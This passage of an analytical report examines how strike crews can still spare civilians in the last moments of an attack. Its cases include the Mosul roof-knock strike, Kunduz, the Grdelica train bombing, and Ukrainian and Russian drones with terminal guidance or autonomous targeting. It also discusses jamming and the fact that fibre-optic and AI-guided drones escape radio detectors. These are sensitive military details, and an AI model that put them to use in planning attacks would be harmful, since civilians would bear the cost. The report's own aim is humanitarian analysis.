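Richard Kemp, a retired colonel who advised the commission, saw no reason for short waits, because an attacker who gives a warning has already given up surprise. That is mostly right, but with an hour's notice an armed group can carry rifles and rockets out of a flat, and neighbours can gather on the roof. A short wait makes some sense for a weapons store that people can empty quickly, but very little for a tunnel entrance.

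### Mosul, April 2016

The United States tried the same method against Islamic State. On 5 April 2016 it targeted a house in Mosul, Iraq, used by a man whom General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of the US-led coalition, called the group's "major distributor of funds". Drone surveillance had shown a woman and her children coming and going. An aircraft then exploded a Hellfire missile above the roof "to ensure that she and the children were out of the building", Gersten told reporters (CNN 2016).

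The crew checked that the warning had worked. Gersten said men trampled the woman as they ran out, but she got clear of the house. The team watching her then began to process the strike. She ran back in just as the aircraft released a guided bomb, according to *US Warplanes Adopt Israeli 'Knock on The Roof' Tactic* (2016). Gersten called it "very difficult for us to watch". The military did not disclose how long it had waited between the warning shot and the bomb, according to GantNews's copy of the CNN story.

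Gersten first spoke of one civilian death. In July 2016 the Department of Defense acknowledged three civilian deaths from a strike on what it called a financial storage facility. The date is the same, and Airwars matches the department's entry to this strike. The entry does not identify the other two dead. They may have been the woman's children, men the crew took for fighters, or visitors nobody had counted.

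Nobody has explained why she went back. Gersten openly acknowledged the failure, but he said the tactic was now part of US operating procedures, and what he described would not have prevented a repeat. The team followed one known person to the door and then assumed she would not return. A woman who runs back into a house just after a missile has exploded over it is probably going for somebody, so her return was also evidence that the house was not empty. If the crew had kept watching for a few minutes after she came out, it might have seen her turn round before it released the weapon.

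A warning shot also disrupts the pattern of life that drones have recorded. People who normally stay in at that hour run out, and others run towards the house to find their relatives. Operators can still use the recordings to list the people to look for, but no longer to predict where they will be.

### Kunduz, September 2009

A German colonel near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, had the chance to give a warning but refused to do so. On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River later that day (Kuplewatzky, *Hanan v Germany and the extraterritorial application of the ECHR*, 2021). The ICRC's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* includes extracts from the later court judgment that describe that night.

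A surveillance aircraft left at 12:48 a.m. because it was low on fuel. At about 1:00 the officer in command, whom the court calls Colonel K., declared "troops in contact", which normally means soldiers are fighting the enemy, although none were. Two American F-15s arrived about ten minutes later. While the pilots and the command centre discussed the size of the bombs, the colonel repeatedly checked with an informant about who was at the tankers. Each time, the informant said there were only insurgents and no civilians. The pilots suggested a "show of force", a low pass over the tankers to scatter the people there. The colonel refused and ordered them to bomb the tankers.

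The strike killed several dozen civilians, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Hanan v. Germany*. Two of them were brothers aged 12 and 8.

The low pass would have sacrificed very little, because the tankers were stuck and would still have been there after the people ran. The colonel's refusal makes more sense if he also wanted to kill the insurgents, who would have run too, and the law requires no warning to fighters. But that reasoning depends entirely on the informant being right about who was there. Asking him again could show only whether he had changed his mind, just as a second reading of the same phone adds little about who is in a house. According to the court's extracts, people were still siphoning fuel when the jets were on their way, and from the air a villager filling a can looks much like an insurgent draining fuel to lighten a truck.

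A low pass would not have shown the pilots which people were fighters either, but it would have made that question less important. Anyone who ran would have been safe from the bombs, and the pilots could have looked again at the sandbank to see who was left.

The boys' father took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights over its investigation of the strike. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court accepted that the European Convention on Human Rights applied and found that German investigators had established the facts thoroughly and reliably. The judges held unanimously that Germany had not violated the right to life, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). They ruled on the quality of the investigation and did not decide whether the colonel should have accepted the pilots' offer.

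### Counting people out

A warning works as a check when someone compares the number of people who come out with the number who were inside. This requires counting the occupants before the warning by watching the building for some hours, ideally through the evening as people come home. In a hypothetical case, an observer counts 14 people in a house by midnight. After a call and a roof knock, 11 come out within ten minutes, and then two go back in. Five people are still inside, although the crowd in the street makes the house look empty.

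As at Kabul, a mismatch in the count is reason enough to wait, whoever the people are. A neighbour may be carrying someone down the stairs. Staff can phone again and ask who is missing, which isn't possible with a recorded message. If two more people come out and nothing else changes, three are still inside, and the commander has to count them as civilians when judging the attack, as Israel's orders require.

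The count misses anyone who went in before the watch began and stayed indoors, so 14 is a minimum. A drone directly overhead can see every side of a detached house, but in a row of adjoining blocks people may leave through a neighbour's door or across the roofs. Seeing as many people leave as were counted inside is therefore good evidence that a farmhouse is empty, but much weaker evidence that a flat in a refugee camp is.

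Israel already did parts of this. It reported that drones watched countless targets for civilians in real time, and that on 13 July 2014 pilots called off an attack on a rocket site in Al-Shati after seeing three people walking nearby. The extra work for warned buildings looks manageable. The 2014 war lasted about 50 days, so 1,000 warned attacks come to about 20 a day. Watching each building by drone for an hour would take 20 drone-hours a day, roughly one aircraft always overhead, or several if the strikes came in bunches. Watching all evening to get the first count would take five or six times as long, and that much drone time is harder to find during a large campaign. A force that can't spare it could still watch the doors for the last hour and wait if anyone goes in.

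Even if someone watches the entrance until the bomb is released and can radio the pilot, a person can run back into the house while the bomb is falling, since getting through the door takes only a few seconds.

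## Grdelica, 1999, and stopping a weapon already in flight

Some weapons leave a crew a few seconds to change its mind after release. On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American F-15E attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia with a bomb that its operator could steer on the way down. A passenger train came into view shortly before impact, and the bomb hit it. The crew circled back and launched a second bomb, which also hit the train.

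The five-carriage train was travelling from Belgrade to Ristovac, near the Macedonian border. Nobody has established how many passengers died. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), written by a committee that reviewed the bombing, put the toll at ten or more. Human Rights Watch (2000) counted 20 dead. According to the Serbian Ministry of Defence's *Twenty Years of Rocketing the Train in Grdelica* (2019), officials identified only 15 victims but assume that more than 50 people died.

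### Seven seconds

The day after the attack, General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told reporters that the pilot had launched the bomb from many miles away and aimed it on a five-inch screen. "With less than a second to go", he said, the pilot saw a flash of movement but could not dump the bomb because "it was locked". Clark then played the video and told his audience to stare at the aim point to see how suddenly the train appeared.

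It appeared suddenly partly because the tape was running too fast. In January 2000 the German newspaper Frankfurter Rundschau showed this with a calculation that the World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan left-wing outlet, reproduced. On the tape, 2.3 seconds pass between the train's clear appearance and the impact. A train that covered that stretch of track in 2.3 seconds would be travelling at about 300 km/h. At 100 km/h, which the reporter thought generous for a Serbian train, it would need three times as long, so the operator had at least 6.9 seconds. CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?* also put the playback at nearly three times normal speed. (The newspaper later argued for 4.7 times, which would give almost 11 seconds.)

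NATO and the Pentagon admitted that the footage had been shown too fast, but their innocent explanations don't quite match. A Pentagon spokesman told CBS that converting the footage normally speeds it up. A NATO officer blamed faulty software on the analysts' computers. NATO's spokesman Jamie Shea told researchers for Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) that analysts sped up tapes to get through the day's footage. NATO had found the mistake in October 1999 but kept the fast version on its website, and the US Air Force saw "no reason" to announce it. The Pentagon spokesman also said the basic facts were unchanged, because the crew could not have diverted the weapon before the train came into view. That is true, but the dispute is about the seconds after the train came into view.

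Clark's figure and the newspaper's can both be right, because Clark described when the pilot noticed the train and the newspaper measured how long it was visible. If they are, the train was on the screen for about six seconds before the person steering the bomb saw it.

For the sake of argument, the committee accepted a study by Ekkehard Wenz, a German critic of NATO's account, and concluded that the operator had "less than 7 or 8 seconds in all probability" to react. It thought this was too little time to blame someone who was in a fast aircraft and doing several things at once. Wenz believed that the operator had aimed at the train. The committee disagreed, because the crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout and the train came into view only after the bomb was in flight. It found that the bridge was a legitimate military objective, since it was said to carry supplies for Serb forces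 in Kosovo. It also found too little evidence about the first bomb to open an investigation.

That is a fair answer to Wenz's accusation, but some of the reasoning is weak. The committee said it did not matter whether the F-15E's pilot or its weapons officer had been steering the bomb, since either would have been busy with tasks such as keeping the aircraft in the air. That describes the pilot much better than the weapons officer, whose job is to control the bombs.

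The committee also noticed that the aim point dropped by a couple of feet a few seconds before impact, and took this as a sign that the target was the bridge. The movement also raises doubt about what Clark meant by "locked", because something was still adjusting the aim. That may have been the bomb's own tracker, though, and a shift of two feet doesn't prove that anyone could have moved the bomb clear of the train.

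Amnesty International argued that, before launch, the attacking aircraft or another one could have flown over the area to look for trains and waited for this one to cross. A train at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, or 1.1 kilometres during a 40-second weapon flight, a duration assumed here for illustration. On those figures, whoever checked for trains had to see more than a kilometre of track in each direction at the moment of launch, which is impossible through a narrow picture of a bridge. According to the US Air Force's explanation of the tape, an accompanying plane filmed the attack. If so, a second crew was nearby and might have been able to look along the line.

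Flying closer would have exposed an aircraft to Serbian air defences. A.P.V. Rogers, the former head of the British Army's legal services, proposed that a crew in that situation should not attack if getting close enough to verify the target is too dangerous, civilians are in real danger without verification, and friendly forces face no immediate threat.

### The second bomb

Clark said the pilot knew he had hit the train but believed he still had to destroy the bridge, so he aimed at the end opposite the one the train had come from. By the time the second bomb got close, smoke and cloud covered the bridge and the wreck had slid forward, which Clark called "an uncanny accident".

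He also called the bridge "relatively long", but the committee cited Wenz's estimate of 50 metres. Passenger carriages are typically about 25 metres long, so two would have filled the bridge, and this train had five. If the estimate is right, no aim point on the bridge was safely away from the train, whether or not the wreck slid.

The committee's members disagreed about whether the second attack showed "an element of recklessness", but they agreed that the tribunal should not investigate. Their own test was whether credible information tended to show that someone may have committed a crime, and their disagreement over recklessness would seem to come close to meeting it.

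But a prosecutor also considers the chances of getting evidence, and those were poor. The committee worked only from documents and spoke to nobody who had directed or flown the missions. The prosecutor's office sent NATO specific questions in February 2000, and NATO's reply three months later did not address the specific incidents. By answering in generalities, an alliance can make an investigation of itself look less promising.

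The committee's leniency over Grdelica is also hard to reconcile with its treatment of the refugee convoy that NATO bombed near Djakovica two days later. In that case, it noted in the airmen's favour that they stopped attacking as soon as they suspected civilians were present. The Grdelica crew attacked again after it knew it had hit a train, yet the committee made the same recommendation in both cases.

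Amnesty International argued that, under the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, the crew should have stopped after the first bomb unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify further deaths. NATO had never claimed that it was. This is a strong criticism because the bridge was a fixed target, and NATO could have attacked it that night, after rescuers had taken the survivors off the train. The smoke over a wreck full of passengers was another reason to wait.

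Fenrick (2001), a retired Canadian military lawyer, had helped to prepare the committee's review but went further than the committee in *Targeting and Proportionality during the NATO Bombing Campaign against Yugoslavia*. He wrote that one may conclude that the civilian casualties in incidents like the train bombing "clearly are disproportionate". He did not think this meant that commanders had failed in their duty, because people who take practicable precautions in good faith can still make mistakes. He classed the train with attacks in which a crew had apparently not recognised that civilians were there, although that description fits only the first bomb.

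In *NATO's War in Kosovo and the Final Report to the Prosecutor*, the law professor Schwabach approved of the committee's decisions on all the incidents but found its reasoning "troubling". He thought the rules as the committee stated them would also clear people who had committed far more deliberate and destructive acts.

NATO eventually changed its rules about bridges, though not because of the train. On 30 May 1999, nearly seven weeks after Grdelica, its aircraft attacked a bridge at Varvarin. Amnesty International said the attack killed 11 civilians and accused NATO of again failing to stop once it was evident that it had hit civilians. After Varvarin, Fenrick writes, NATO stopped attacking targets such as bridges when civilians were likely to be nearby. Such a rule would probably have protected the train far better than a faster reaction by the weapons officer, since the attack took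 place shortly before noon on a working passenger line.

### Which weapons allow a change of mind

Crews can steer some weapons until they hit, either by moving crosshairs on a picture the weapon sends back or by shining a laser on the target for the bomb to follow. Both accounts of the Grdelica bombs describe weapons of this type. The committee called them laser-guided, while officials in Washington told The New York Times that the weapon was an AGM-130, which flies by satellite guidance until the crew steers it by video near the target.

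Other weapons fly to coordinates on their own but carry a data link through which an operator can send a new aim point. Operators can redirect current American Tomahawk cruise missiles this way during a flight of an hour or more. The operator may not be able to see the target, so the long flight helps civilians only if someone else, such as a drone crew, is watching the place and can reach the operator.

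Shells, unguided bombs and many satellite-guided bombs cannot be redirected once fired or released. The JDAM, often called a smart bomb, is a kit that adds satellite guidance to an ordinary bomb. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes it as a "coordinate-seeking weapon". In its basic form, it goes to the point the crew entered, even if people have arrived there since. The Israeli military gave a similar explanation for the deaths at the Kaware house in 2014, saying that people came back while a bomb was falling and nobody could divert it.

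A weapon's time in the air helps protect civilians only if a person uses it to check for them. Jensen cites the Israeli Harpy NG, a drone that can circle for up to nine hours and attacks radars that match its settings. Its designers control it by limiting where it may search, so that nobody has to monitor it. Jamming can also cut the link to a monitored weapon, which is then as hard to stop as a shell.

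### The last thirteen seconds

Suppose that a bomb takes 40 seconds to reach its target, and that 10 seconds before impact is the last moment when the operator can still steer it somewhere safe. The operator needs 3 seconds to see a person, understand what that means and act. All the figures are invented. The time in which a sighting can still save someone is

40 − 10 − 3 = 27 seconds.

Nobody can help a person who first comes into view during the remaining 13 seconds. The table shows how that interval changes if the operator cannot divert the bomb or needs 15 seconds to get permission.

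| Arrangement | When a sighting can still save someone | Interval in which it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| The crew cannot divert the bomb | Never | 40 seconds |
| The operator must ask an officer first | The first 12 seconds | 28 seconds |
| The operator can act alone | The first 27 seconds | 13 seconds |

The 13 seconds do not depend on the length of the flight. A crew that fires from closer and cannot divert its weapon during a flight of about 21 seconds, like the missile's in Kabul, has a longer blind interval than a distant crew that can.

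The observer also has to consider people outside the blast area who could enter it. In 13 seconds a person walks about 18 metres, a car at 50 km/h covers 180 metres, and a train at 100 km/h covers 360. Before the last chance to divert, anyone within those distances and heading towards the target should count as already there.

The 10-second limit depends on how far the bomb has to move. A bomb that can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, another invented figure, moves ½ × 10 × *t*² metres in *t* seconds, which is 500 metres in 10 seconds, 80 metres in 4 seconds and 5 metres in 1 second. At Grdelica, an operator with 6.9 seconds who took 3 of them to react would have had 3.9 left, enough to move such a bomb about 76 metres. That might have put it in the river bed or on the hillside instead of in a carriage, though an explosion so close could still have injured passengers.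 An operator with under a second could not have reacted in time. The real bomb may have turned more slowly, so the passengers had a small chance at most, and whether they had any depends on the speed of the tape.

### What a safe diversion needs

An operator with 3 seconds to react has no time to search for a safe place to divert the bomb, so planners have to choose one in advance. It must be within the weapon's reach and far enough from the target and any houses that the blast will not hurt anyone. Somebody must also check it shortly before release, because people may be harvesting in a field that was empty in the planning photograph.

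A crowded city may have no empty place to divert a bomb to. Diverting the bomb could have saved the woman in Mosul who ran back into a house as it left the aircraft, but only if there was an empty plot nearby. Where planners can't find one, a clear view before release matters much more, and using a smaller weapon or striking at a later hour may be the only real precaution.

Someone also has to be watching for people. Clark defended the crew by telling reporters that anyone "focused right on your job as a pilot" would have seen the train appear suddenly. That is a good defence, but it is also a reason to use a separate observer of the kind the Kabul strike cell lacked, with a wider view than the one used for steering. Giugni (2024), in *Grdelica train bombing*, a set of teaching slides on the law of war, asks students what could have prevented the deaths. A second observer is a plausible answer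 for the first bomb. For the second, the crew needed an order to stop once they had hit civilians, and to attack again only after someone had a clear view of the bridge.

The operator needs permission before the flight to divert the weapon without asking. Commanders may object that an operator cannot judge whether a few deaths would be excessive, and that a nervous one will call off good strikes. A mistaken diversion hardly matters when the target is a bridge or a warehouse, since it wastes a bomb and the target is still there the next day. It matters more when the target is a person whom intelligence staff have spent months finding. In that case, the commander can decide before release how many bystanders would make the strike unacceptable, so the operator only has to count them.

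### Strikes that crews called off

Armed forces sometimes stop attacks because someone has seen a civilian. An opinion article in Israel National News reports that in May 2023 the Israeli military dropped a plan to hit an Islamic Jihad commander in Gaza because someone had spotted a girl playing nearby. It also describes video from 2014 of a drone mission that ended when children appeared on a roof, and says recordings of the orders to abort are public. Both decisions apparently came before anyone fired, so these cases are evidence that a last check can work, but not that a weapon can be diverted in flight.

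The article's writer, Sheri Oz, presents these cases as typical of Israeli command culture. She raises them to ask whether the air force should have aborted its bombing of a crowded seafront café in Gaza on 30 June 2025, in an area that the military had not told people to leave. The military said it had used aerial surveillance beforehand to assess the risk to civilians, and opened a review. The case of the girl in 2023 shows that Israeli crews and commanders can stop a strike for one child, but not how often they do.

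Outsiders mostly see the footage that a military decides to release. NATO showed its Grdelica video within a day, when it seemed to prove that the crew had no time. The Pentagon released its footage of the Kabul strike only after The New York Times sued. Militaries have reason to publicize videos of aborted attacks and to withhold those a prosecutor could use as evidence, such as one of a crew that saw a child and fired anyway. The published examples will therefore tend to show restraint even if restraint is rare.

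It is unclear whether any armed force regularly publishes a count of the strikes it calls off, and the Israeli examples come without a total. Suppose a force releases ten genuine videos of aborted attacks from one campaign. If its crews saw unexpected civilians 20 times, they stopped at least half the time. If they saw them 1,000 times, they could have stopped in 1% of cases or in nearly all of them. A useful count would include attacks that crews stopped before release, weapons they diverted afterwards, and attacks that went ahead after somebody had reported civilians.

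Anyone checking such figures would need the original recordings, but in January 2000, less than nine months after the attack on the train, the US Air Force said the bomber's own videos were no longer available.

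## Ukraine: drones that finish the attack after the operator loses the picture

A pilot can steer a weapon away from a passer-by only while receiving a picture from it. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, pilots of small attack drones often lose the picture shortly before the strike, and both armies now use software that completes the attack after that happens.

Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, small aircraft that carry an explosive and a camera. The pilot watches the video through goggles. By 2025 Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

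### Why the picture fails near the target

An ordinary FPV drone sends its video by radio, which travels in roughly straight lines. The drone has a clear path to its pilot when it is high over a field, but as it dives, trees and buildings get in the way, and at long range the curve of the earth does too. The picture is therefore most likely to break up during the final dive, when the pilot most needs it.

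Jammers add to the problem by transmitting noise on the frequencies that carry the video and the pilot's commands. Both armies put them beside valuable targets such as command bunkers, artillery and air defences, so the interference is strongest as a drone arrives.

Terminal guidance gets around this by having the weapon steer itself through the last part of its flight. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of Underdog, a module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells to drone makers. The pilot flew towards a black SUV, placed a square cursor over it, confirmed the choice and lifted his hands from the controller. The software put the drone into a dive and followed the car however the driver turned. Just before impact, the pilot took back control and banked away.

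The radio link held throughout that test, but it failed in an attack near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border where Russian jammers had already defeated two ordinary drones. A Ukrainian pilot and his navigator compared the video with a digital map, agreed on a building and released a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. They lost contact as it descended, but it still hit the wall. A second drone filmed the explosion, but nobody could tell whether it had harmed any soldiers. The crew had checked that this was the right building but could not see who was inside.

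### Following a target and choosing one

In both of these flights, a person chose the target and software followed it. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that follows a marked truck engages its target but doesn't select it. Most Ukrainian systems seem to be similarly limited. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that they typically don't find, select and engage targets on their own.

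On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Operators had sent it to the station, and software was to pick the final aim point, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Its developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a nearby building and never reached the tanks. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

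All the coverage goes back to one New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials and on experts who examined wreckage. Their evidence that the drone flew without an operator is fairly good. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). Investigators also found a small Nvidia computer on board with unencrypted terrain images and code listing the kinds of objects to attack. Nvidia confirmed what the hardware was. But Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

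The software has drawn most of the attention, but the people who chose the target made the worse decision. They aimed an explosive at a city petrol station, where customers come and go throughout the day, and apparently wanted it to hit the gas tanks. Unless the station was supplying the army, it was a civilian object, and no last check could have made the attack lawful. Even if it was, someone still had to check who was at the pumps, and no one could see them.

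Several arrangements fall between an operator marking a truck and a drone picking a propane tank on its own. In some, software may suggest the target. A soldier quoted by Мартищенко in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator") was delighted that the AI could spot and box a target a kilometre away that the pilot might not see at all. A pilot who approves such a box formally chooses the target, but has little basis for disagreeing with the software.

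Software can also take over the search for a target when a drone loses its link to the operator. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* gives Ukraine's account of its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, in which drones that lost their signal used AI to find and strike their targets. Few civilians are near parked bombers, so the risk to them was comparatively low.

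The most extreme case is a Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut about two years ago. Drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that soldiers launched ten quadcopters with no video link and that "everything it sees will be killed", according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026). Operators then flew in other drones and found that the quadcopters had hit a truck and a couple of soldiers. His account is the only public evidence for the trial. If it is accurate, the operators had camera drones available to look at the area and used them after the attack.

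### How many there are and how well they hit

Most figures on these drones come from people who make them, buy them or study them with the makers' help. In March 2025 Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine had about 10,000 AI-guided drones, though she said there might be many more. She thought that each was three or four times as likely to hit its target as a remotely controlled drone, and that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year.

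The share of FPV drones with AI modules probably fell well short of half in 2025. In early June, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. NORDA says it had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of the year, which is about 1% of one year's FPV production. Other companies also sold modules, but they would have needed to sell about forty times as many as NORDA to bring the total to half.

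AI guidance spread faster among larger drones in 2026. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets into Russia in three months, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance. Hornets are American-made drones with a range of over 200 km. The article also cites a Russian security source who said that most Ukrainian drones fly pre-programmed routes, while operators keep active control of some that are aimed at high-value targets. If so, operators keep a live picture for the most valuable targets, much as the most valuable targets in Gaza received careful planning.

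An officer in Ukraine's 13th Khartia Brigade, whose crew flew the Borysivka attack, told the Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. A drone operator named Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw" and handled moving vehicles badly on rough ground. Both can be right along with Bondar, because the software is less accurate than a good pilot with a clear picture but more accurate than a good pilot who has lost it. Hit rates also don't measure harm to bystanders, since a drone that strikes the correct truck counts as a success even if people are walking past it.

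### What can change in twenty-five seconds

Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second and the picture fails at the moment of release. The table shows how long nobody is watching and how far someone walking at 1.4 metres a second gets in that time. The last two columns use the random-arrival model from the start of this report, with invented rates of one new person an hour at a quiet site and one every 20 seconds on a busy pavement.

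| Distance at release | Time unseen | Distance a person walks | Chance of a new arrival, quiet site | Chance of a new arrival, busy pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 20 seconds | 28 m | 0.6% | 63% |
| 500 m | 25 seconds | 35 m | 0.7% | 71% |
| 1,000 m | 50 seconds | 70 m | 1.4% | 92% |
| 2,000 m | 100 seconds | 140 m | 2.7% | 99% |

Early Underdog modules could take over a drone 400 metres from its target, and by summer 2025 the limit was 2,000 metres. At the same speed, the time between takeover and impact is five times longer. The area from which someone could walk to the target in that time is 25 times larger, about six hectares instead of a quarter of a hectare. A pilot looking through a zoomed-in window at one truck will not have searched that much ground.

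These are worst cases, because the link often survives part of the dive. A pilot who still has a picture can wait until very late to turn away, since a small drone turns much faster than a falling bomb. If seeing a person and reacting takes three seconds and banking away takes one (both figures are invented), the pilot can avoid hitting anyone seen more than four seconds before impact. A person walking covers less than six metres in four seconds.

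Losing the operator's last look therefore matters little when the target is a gun in a field that civilians left long ago, and a great deal when it is a car in a town. It also matters less if the alternative is a shell or a satellite-guided bomb that nobody can redirect. A pilot who hands over control 500 metres from the target has seen it more recently, and the drone follows the object the pilot chose instead of flying to a point on a map.

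Target-tracking software finds the marked object again in each new frame and steers the drone towards it. If the target is a truck, a program that does only this treats a woman who steps out from behind it as background. If she walks in front of the truck, the program may lose it or start following her instead. To watch for civilians and turn away from them, the drone would need a separate function that recognises people, which some engineers have proposed.

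A lost target is a harder problem than an unexpected person, because the drone is going to come down somewhere. Software can be set to do one of several things:

- It can fly on to where the target was last, and hit whoever is there now.
- It can look for something similar, in which case it has begun to choose targets, and a neighbour's van may be the closest match.
- It can break off and come down somewhere empty, if there is such a place in reach. This protects civilians best but wastes the drone.

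Makers advertise range and hits more readily than what a drone does after a failed lock, so outsiders usually can't tell which of these behaviors a given model has. An army buying the drones could require the third wherever civilians still live. The Times reporter noted that the SUV test was easy, with one car in daylight and no traffic or parked vehicles to confuse the drone. In a town, the drone would usually have to pick out its target among both.

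### Drones on a cable

Some drones send video and receive commands through a hair-thin optical fibre that they unwind behind them, instead of by radio. Jammers cannot interfere with the fibre, so the operator can see the target, and anyone near it, until impact.

Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chair of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian companies concentrated on AI for the last stretch of flight while Russia scaled up fibre-optic drones, which proved far more effective. Ukraine has since scaled them up too, and they now make up 70% of the drones its National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

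When a drone's signal may be jammed, controlling it through a fibre-optic cable is better for civilians than letting software finish the attack, though armies are adopting cables for other reasons. The spool is heavy, the fibre can snag or snap, and the drone can't fly further than its cable reaches, so software remains attractive for long flights.

| Type of drone | Who picks the target | Who can see it in the last 25 seconds | Who can stop the attack |
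|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, no terminal guidance | The pilot | The pilot, until the link fails | The pilot, until the link fails |
| Radio with terminal guidance | The pilot, perhaps from a suggestion | The pilot, until the link fails | The pilot, until the link fails |
| Fibre-optic | The pilot | The pilot | The pilot |
| No link, as at Zaporizhzhia | An operator picks the place and software the object | Nobody | Nobody |

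The first two rows look alike, but after the link fails, an ordinary drone usually crashes, while a guided one usually reaches its target.

Drones that use cables or onboard software can leave civilians without warning. Conventional detectors pick up a drone's radio signals. Three days before the petrol station strike, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new AI-equipped drones might evade these detectors. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable are just as hard to detect this way. Without an alarm, someone filling a car loses a chance to run for cover, a protection that doesn't depend on the attacker's conscience.

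### Operators who could see

UN investigators found that drone operators in Kherson, a province in southern Ukraine, meant to kill civilians they could see. This report has so far assumed that an operator who sees a civilian would rather not kill one.

The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, in *They are hunting us* (2025), examined drone attacks along the Ukrainian-held right bank of the Dnipro river. Since July 2024 Russian operators had attacked civilians in Kherson city and 16 other places over more than 100 km. The commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of attacking civilians and the crime against humanity of murder, mainly to spread terror. About 150 civilians had died, according to JURIST's *UN investigators*. By September the commission had evidence of similar attacks along 300 km of the river, reaching into two more provinces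 (UN Ukraine, *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure*, 2025). In October it also found that the attacks amounted to forcible transfer, because they were designed to drive people from their homes (UN News, 2025). Russia denies targeting civilians.

The operators were watching live video from the drones, which gave them the close, recent view that the planners at Minab and the officers in Gaza lacked, and they used it to aim. The commission drew on more than 300 videos, over 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews, according to the Kyiv Independent.

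A last look doesn't protect civilians if the operator wants to hit them, and whatever keeps the picture clear helps that operator too. A jammer over a Kherson street protects the people living there, but a Russian pilot can fly a drone controlled by cable straight past it. With terminal guidance, the same pilot could mark a minibus and let the drone finish the attack. Nazar Bigun, the physicist who co-founded NORDA, told the Times that he thinks "we created the monster", but he continues his work because he believes Ukraine needs it.

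The Kherson findings also show that footage can serve as evidence, even when the operator has no wish to spare civilians. It can prove what the operator saw, and in Kherson it helped investigators prove intent. A drone that loses its link leaves no video of its last seconds. In the Zaporizhzhia case, investigators had to infer the intended target from code on a broken computer, which they could do only because no one had encrypted it.

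Piloted drones killed about 150 people in one province in under a year, while the documented toll of the Russian autonomous drones is three. This doesn't show that software is safer, because piloted drones are vastly more common and Russia had been testing the autonomous ones in Zaporizhzhia only since May.

### The military case and the argument over rules

Ukraine favors terminal guidance because it is fighting a larger army and jamming stops many of its drones. The software gets more drones through and lets less skilled soldiers carry out attacks. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded the drone software company The Fourth Law, told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that a fully autonomous drone will be "like a grenade", something any soldier with basic skills can use. Analysts counted 130 hits on Russian logistics vehicles by mid-range drones with AI guidance in May 2026 (RSIS (2026)).

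There is also a humanitarian argument for this software, because drones that miss can endanger people who live near the front. If an ordinary drone hit one time in five (an invented rate), a crew would need five on average to destroy a truck, and four of them would land somewhere else. At three or four times that hit rate, the crew would need fewer than two on average, and fewer than one would miss. But the argument supports software that follows a target a person has just looked at, and it weakens as the operator hands over control farther from the target.

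The rules in Ukraine are unsettled. UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet, writes that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. Meduza, citing former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, reports that Ukraine is testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. If a person verifies a target when the drone is 2,000 metres away, 100 seconds remain before impact, which is hard to call the final stage.

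Andrew Hoskins, a professor at Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "nonsensical" because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. That is a real worry for a soldier who approves a box around something he can't see, but much less so for a pilot who found the target himself.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, called for a treaty by 2026 in Swissinfo's *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024). *The machines must not choose who dies* (August 2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, argued for banning autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limiting the others.

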